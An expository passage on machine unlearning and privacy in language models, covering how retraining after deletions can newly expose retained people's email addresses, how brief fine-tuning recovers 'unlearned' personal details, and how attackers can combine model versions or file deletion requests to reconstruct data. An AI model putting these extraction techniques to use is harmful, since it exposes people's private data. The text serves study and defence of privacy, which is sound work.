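Adding and removing addresses both expose others in the dataset. The two experiments partly make the same comparison in opposite directions, because removing a random tenth of the addresses from the full dataset gives a dataset just like the ninth of the ten nested ones. The addition results suggest that a model trained on this smaller dataset will usually reveal fewer of the remaining addresses than the full model does, at least under top-k sampling. But it may reveal some that the full model doesn't.

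Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the full model reveals 100 of the addresses that will stay in the data. After the removal, the retrained model reveals 80 of them, 60 of which the full model also revealed. 40 people are no longer exposed by this test, but 20 others are newly exposed even though their own data has not changed. Adding data raises the average risk to existing people, and removing it can lower the average while still leaving some people worse off.

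In the removal experiment, the models retrained after a removal revealed "strictly more unique PII" than the controls, which had trained on more addresses. If this refers to the total number of addresses revealed, it conflicts with the addition experiment, where extraction also rose with the number of addresses under greedy decoding. If it refers only to addresses that the original model had not revealed, there is no conflict. The second reading seems more likely, since the controls were meant to explain the new addresses.

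The total for the latest model understates what an outsider can learn if they also have access to the earlier one. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this for membership inference on image classifiers. After a removal, a model's confidence stays fairly stable on the training images that remain and shifts more on images it has never seen. Someone who can query both versions can use this difference to work out which images are still in the training data. With extraction, they only need to keep the addresses that each version reveals. In the example above, the two versions together expose 120 of the people who stayed, although the second exposes fewer than the first.

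## What a promise to remove data can guarantee

When a developer agrees to remove a person's data from a model, the person might expect that the data no longer influences the model, that the model will never output it, or that the removal leaves nobody else worse off. Retraining without the data guarantees only the first.

### Does the data still influence the model?

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, write the unlearning guarantee as a pair of inequalities. Let U be the model after unlearning and R a model retrained without the deleted records. For every set B of possible models,

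P(U ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ B) + δ, and

P(R ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ B) + δ.

In exact unlearning, which includes retraining on the remaining data, ε and δ are both zero.

Now consider an invented employee called Priya, who stays in the dataset, and let B be all the models that reveal Priya's address. Suppose that training on the full dataset produces such a model 1% of the time, and that retraining after other people's deletions does so 20% of the time. Exact unlearning has to reproduce any new exposure that retraining causes, so it also produces such a model 20% of the time. The inequalities compare these two 20% figures and don't include the original 1%, so the unlearning is perfect by this standard. A method that kept Priya's risk at 1% would fail the standard, because it would produce these models less often than retraining does.

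*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) attributes the problem to defining unlearning as perfect retraining. That definition specifies what the outputs are but doesn't limit what they reveal, which a privacy definition has to do.

Even the promise about influence depends on how far back the retraining goes. Borkar and colleagues retrained from the base model, which removes an address from the fine-tuning data but not from any earlier pre-training text. Pre-training a large model again is often too expensive. Splitting the data into shards reduces the cost, but Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can't add this to an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

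Deleting a person's data can also reveal that it was used for training, if an attacker can query an old copy of the model as well as the new one. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes a membership inference attack that compares a model's outputs before and after a deletion. If the predictions for a record change noticeably, the record was probably in the training data and then removed. The loss of privacy was especially large in models that generalise well, which usually resist membership inference better than others.

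Approximate unlearning is cheaper, but it may hide the data without removing it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and personal details from the Enron archive, then tried 19 approximate methods. One was gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse to make the chosen data less likely. The researchers asked each model for people's details, then fine-tuned it briefly on 50 examples and asked again:

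| Model | Details recovered by asking | Details recovered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 60.6% |
| After gradient ascent | 0.5% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned without the Enron data | 0.02% | 13.1% |

Under direct questioning, gradient ascent looks nearly as good as retraining, but the extra fine-tuning recovered more than half of the details. That fine-tuning took ten passes over the examples for this model and three for the other two. The most resistant method kept recovery to 18%, but it also cut the model's score on questions about the news articles from 27.4 to 8.4.

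### Can the model still output the data?

Models can assemble phone numbers as well as email addresses. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may still generate a particular phone number even if a developer deletes every copy of it, because the model has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.

The last row of the table may include some cases of this. The model fine-tuned without the Enron data still gave 13.1% of the details once it had seen 50 examples. It may have memorized some of these details in pre-training, because the archive is public. It could have assembled others from the name in the question and a format it had just learned.

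Liu and colleagues found that longer passages can also survive deletion if similar text remains. Their retrained models could still complete about 40% of the deleted sequences, and this share was fairly stable from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of sequences that it had never seen verbatim. Many of these were licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions, so the 74.4% is a poor guide to how often a rare personal detail would survive.

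Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They took passages of about 250 tokens, too recent for the models to have seen, and made up to 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the original passages word for word. A developer searching the training data for that passage would have found no exact copy. Similarly, a simple search for someone's email address could miss altered forms, such as one with "at" written out, that remain in the data.

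The user's prompt can supply missing information too. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with records from similar people. If a user provides that person's home address and demographic details, the model may infer something sensitive about the person's health.

A developer can filter out particular outputs before they reach the user. But the filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the system as a whole still holds some trace of the deleted information. For an email address, the trace could be a hash, a scrambled version that a computer can compare but not easily reverse. Hashing gives predictable addresses only limited protection, because anyone who obtained the hashes could test likely guesses.

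### Is anyone else worse off?

The removal experiment suggests that retraining can expose people who stay in the data, and theory shows that the harm can be much greater. Suppose a service publishes the median of five salaries: 30, 34, 41, 47 and 52 thousand. An attacker adds four fake salaries of 900 thousand, which moves the median to 52. The attacker then has two of the fakes deleted, which lowers the median to 47, and then the other two, which lowers it to 41. Each median is exactly what the service would have published if the deleted records had never existed, but the attacker has learned three real salaries instead of one.

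Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that, for certain tasks, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset just by making deletion requests. The number of records the attacker needs to control can grow arbitrarily slowly with the size of the dataset. Without deletions, the same tasks can be computed securely. The proof doesn't imply that language models are this vulnerable, but it rules out any general claim that perfect retraining protects the people whose data remains.

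They also find that existing definitions of unlearning either permit such attacks or are so strict that they rule out even publishing an exact sum. They propose a definition that limits what deletions reveal about everyone else while still allowing sums and statistical learning.

Researchers have paid much less attention to people whose data stays in the training set than to those who request deletion. Qian and colleagues' overview of attacks has 17 entries, of which only two concern the remaining data, and neither involves a large language model. All five defences in the overview protect only the deleted data.

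Fu and colleagues do study the retained data. They report that more CIFAR-10 images were flagged as training data after retraining. They also report rises of 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points for three approximate methods, again without a false-positive rate.

The nearest evidence for language models comes from Chen and colleagues, who had each method remove only some of the personal details and then tested the model on the rest. They treat the rest as private data that the developer failed to find, but it could equally represent people who never asked for deletion. When they submitted a fifth of the details for removal, gradient ascent reduced direct recovery of the others to 0.43%, about the same as for the details it was meant to remove. They call this spread of forgetting a ripple effect; in Borkar's experiments, exposure spread instead.

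To find out what connects the details, they measured how much less likely each one became after unlearning and compared this with how closely its gradient matched the average gradient of the deleted details. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters increases its error on a text fastest. The correlation was 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for another common unlearning method, negative preference optimization. Links between people who had emailed each other had almost no correlation with forgetting (−0.047).

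Simple calculus predicts part of this result. If g is the average gradient of the deleted details and h is the gradient of some other detail, a small step of size η along g changes the model's error on the other detail by about

η (g · h).

When g · h is positive, the model partly forgets the other detail, but when it is negative, the same step makes that detail more likely to appear.

Some of the 19 methods did increase exposure. One, which trains the model on altered answers while continuing ordinary training on the text to be kept, raised the recovery rate from 14.5% to 38.9% for details that nobody had submitted for removal. Perhaps the new training taught the model to give personal details when asked, which would resemble the reinforcement learning result. Borkar's team did not test approximate unlearning, so whether it reproduces their removal effect remains unknown.

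### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let T be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. T is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set B of models,

P(T(D) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · P(T(D′) ∈ B) + δ.

The differential privacy guarantee resembles the unlearning guarantee, but it compares training with a record to training without it, while unlearning compares two ways of producing a model without the record.

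Let D contain Priya's address, let D′ be the same dataset without it, and let B again be the models that reveal it. Suppose a model trained on D′ would still reveal the address with probability 0.001, by assembling it from common parts. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, including the address can raise that probability to at most e × 0.001, or about 0.0027. The inequality holds for every dataset, so this limit still applies after other people's data is added or removed, as long as the probability without her address stays at 0.001.

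| ε | Largest increase | Limit on Priya's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.74% |
| 5 | 148 times | 14.8% |

But other people's data can change the baseline. If a hundred colleagues add addresses in the same format, Priya's becomes easier to guess. If the baseline doubled to 0.002, the limit at ε = 1 would also double, to about 0.0054. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this increase because it limits only what leaks because of Priya's own record.

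The inequality also directly limits how much other people joining or leaving can change Priya's risk, but this limit weakens quickly as more people do so. At ε = 1, one such change can multiply her risk by at most 2.7. For ten people the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large to be useful. Comparing Priya's risk with what it would be without her own data gives a much stronger guarantee. Releasing several models weakens that guarantee. If an attacker combines two models, each trained with ε = 1, the combined guarantee is only ε = 2.

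If a developer trains a model with differential privacy and then ignores a request to delete one record, the unchanged model already satisfies the inequalities for approximate unlearning, with the same ε and δ, because the record had little influence on it. The person who made the request may reasonably want more than this guarantee.

In practice, developers usually limit the size of each training example's gradient and add random noise to the combined gradient before each update. This makes the model less accurate. When Fu and colleagues trained a small image classifier this way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 68.0% to 49.8% at ε = 5 and to 47.0% at ε = 2. The accuracy of a language model with 70 million parameters, which sorted sentences into five classes, fell from 46.3% to 31.2% at ε = 5 and to 27.8% at ε = 2. Random guessing would score about 20% on that task.

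Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, showed that developers can pre-train a whole language model with differential privacy. It has one billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion. Google said it performed comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than all of one person's data. If someone's address appears in 20 sequences, the limit at ε = 2 becomes e⁴⁰ times the baseline, which is too large to limit anything in practice. An office worker's address can appear in thousands of messages. A developer could treat everything about one person as a single record, but would then need to know which data concerns whom, and would usually have to add more noise.

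The onion effect is evidence against removing only the most exposed records, even though that looks like an easier alternative. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences without rigorous guarantees are unlikely to prevent memorization.

### Audits and deletion law

Without a formal guarantee, developers have to rely on audits, and an audit applies only to the model and dataset tested. Carlini and colleagues recommend updating audits whenever the training data changes. They also warn that a reassuring result can give people a false sense of security, because a few other users' deletions could sharply increase their risk. After deletions, a developer should therefore test the remaining addresses as well as check that the deleted ones are gone.

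Because of assisted memorization and the reinforcement learning result, audits should also cover data from earlier stages of training. After approximate unlearning, the developer should briefly fine-tune the model and test it again. This matters most if outsiders can download the model or pay to fine-tune it, since they could then recover the data themselves.

Bogen and colleagues note that a deletion request under Article 17 of the GDPR may have nothing to do with suppressing a model's outputs, and they consider deleting a whole model in response to one request an extreme reading of the law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 (Opinion 28/2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it,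 or of obtaining such data through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities are to decide this case by case. Since that chance can change when other people's data is added or removed, a model that passes this test could fail it after the next retraining, even if the developer has handled every deletion request correctly.
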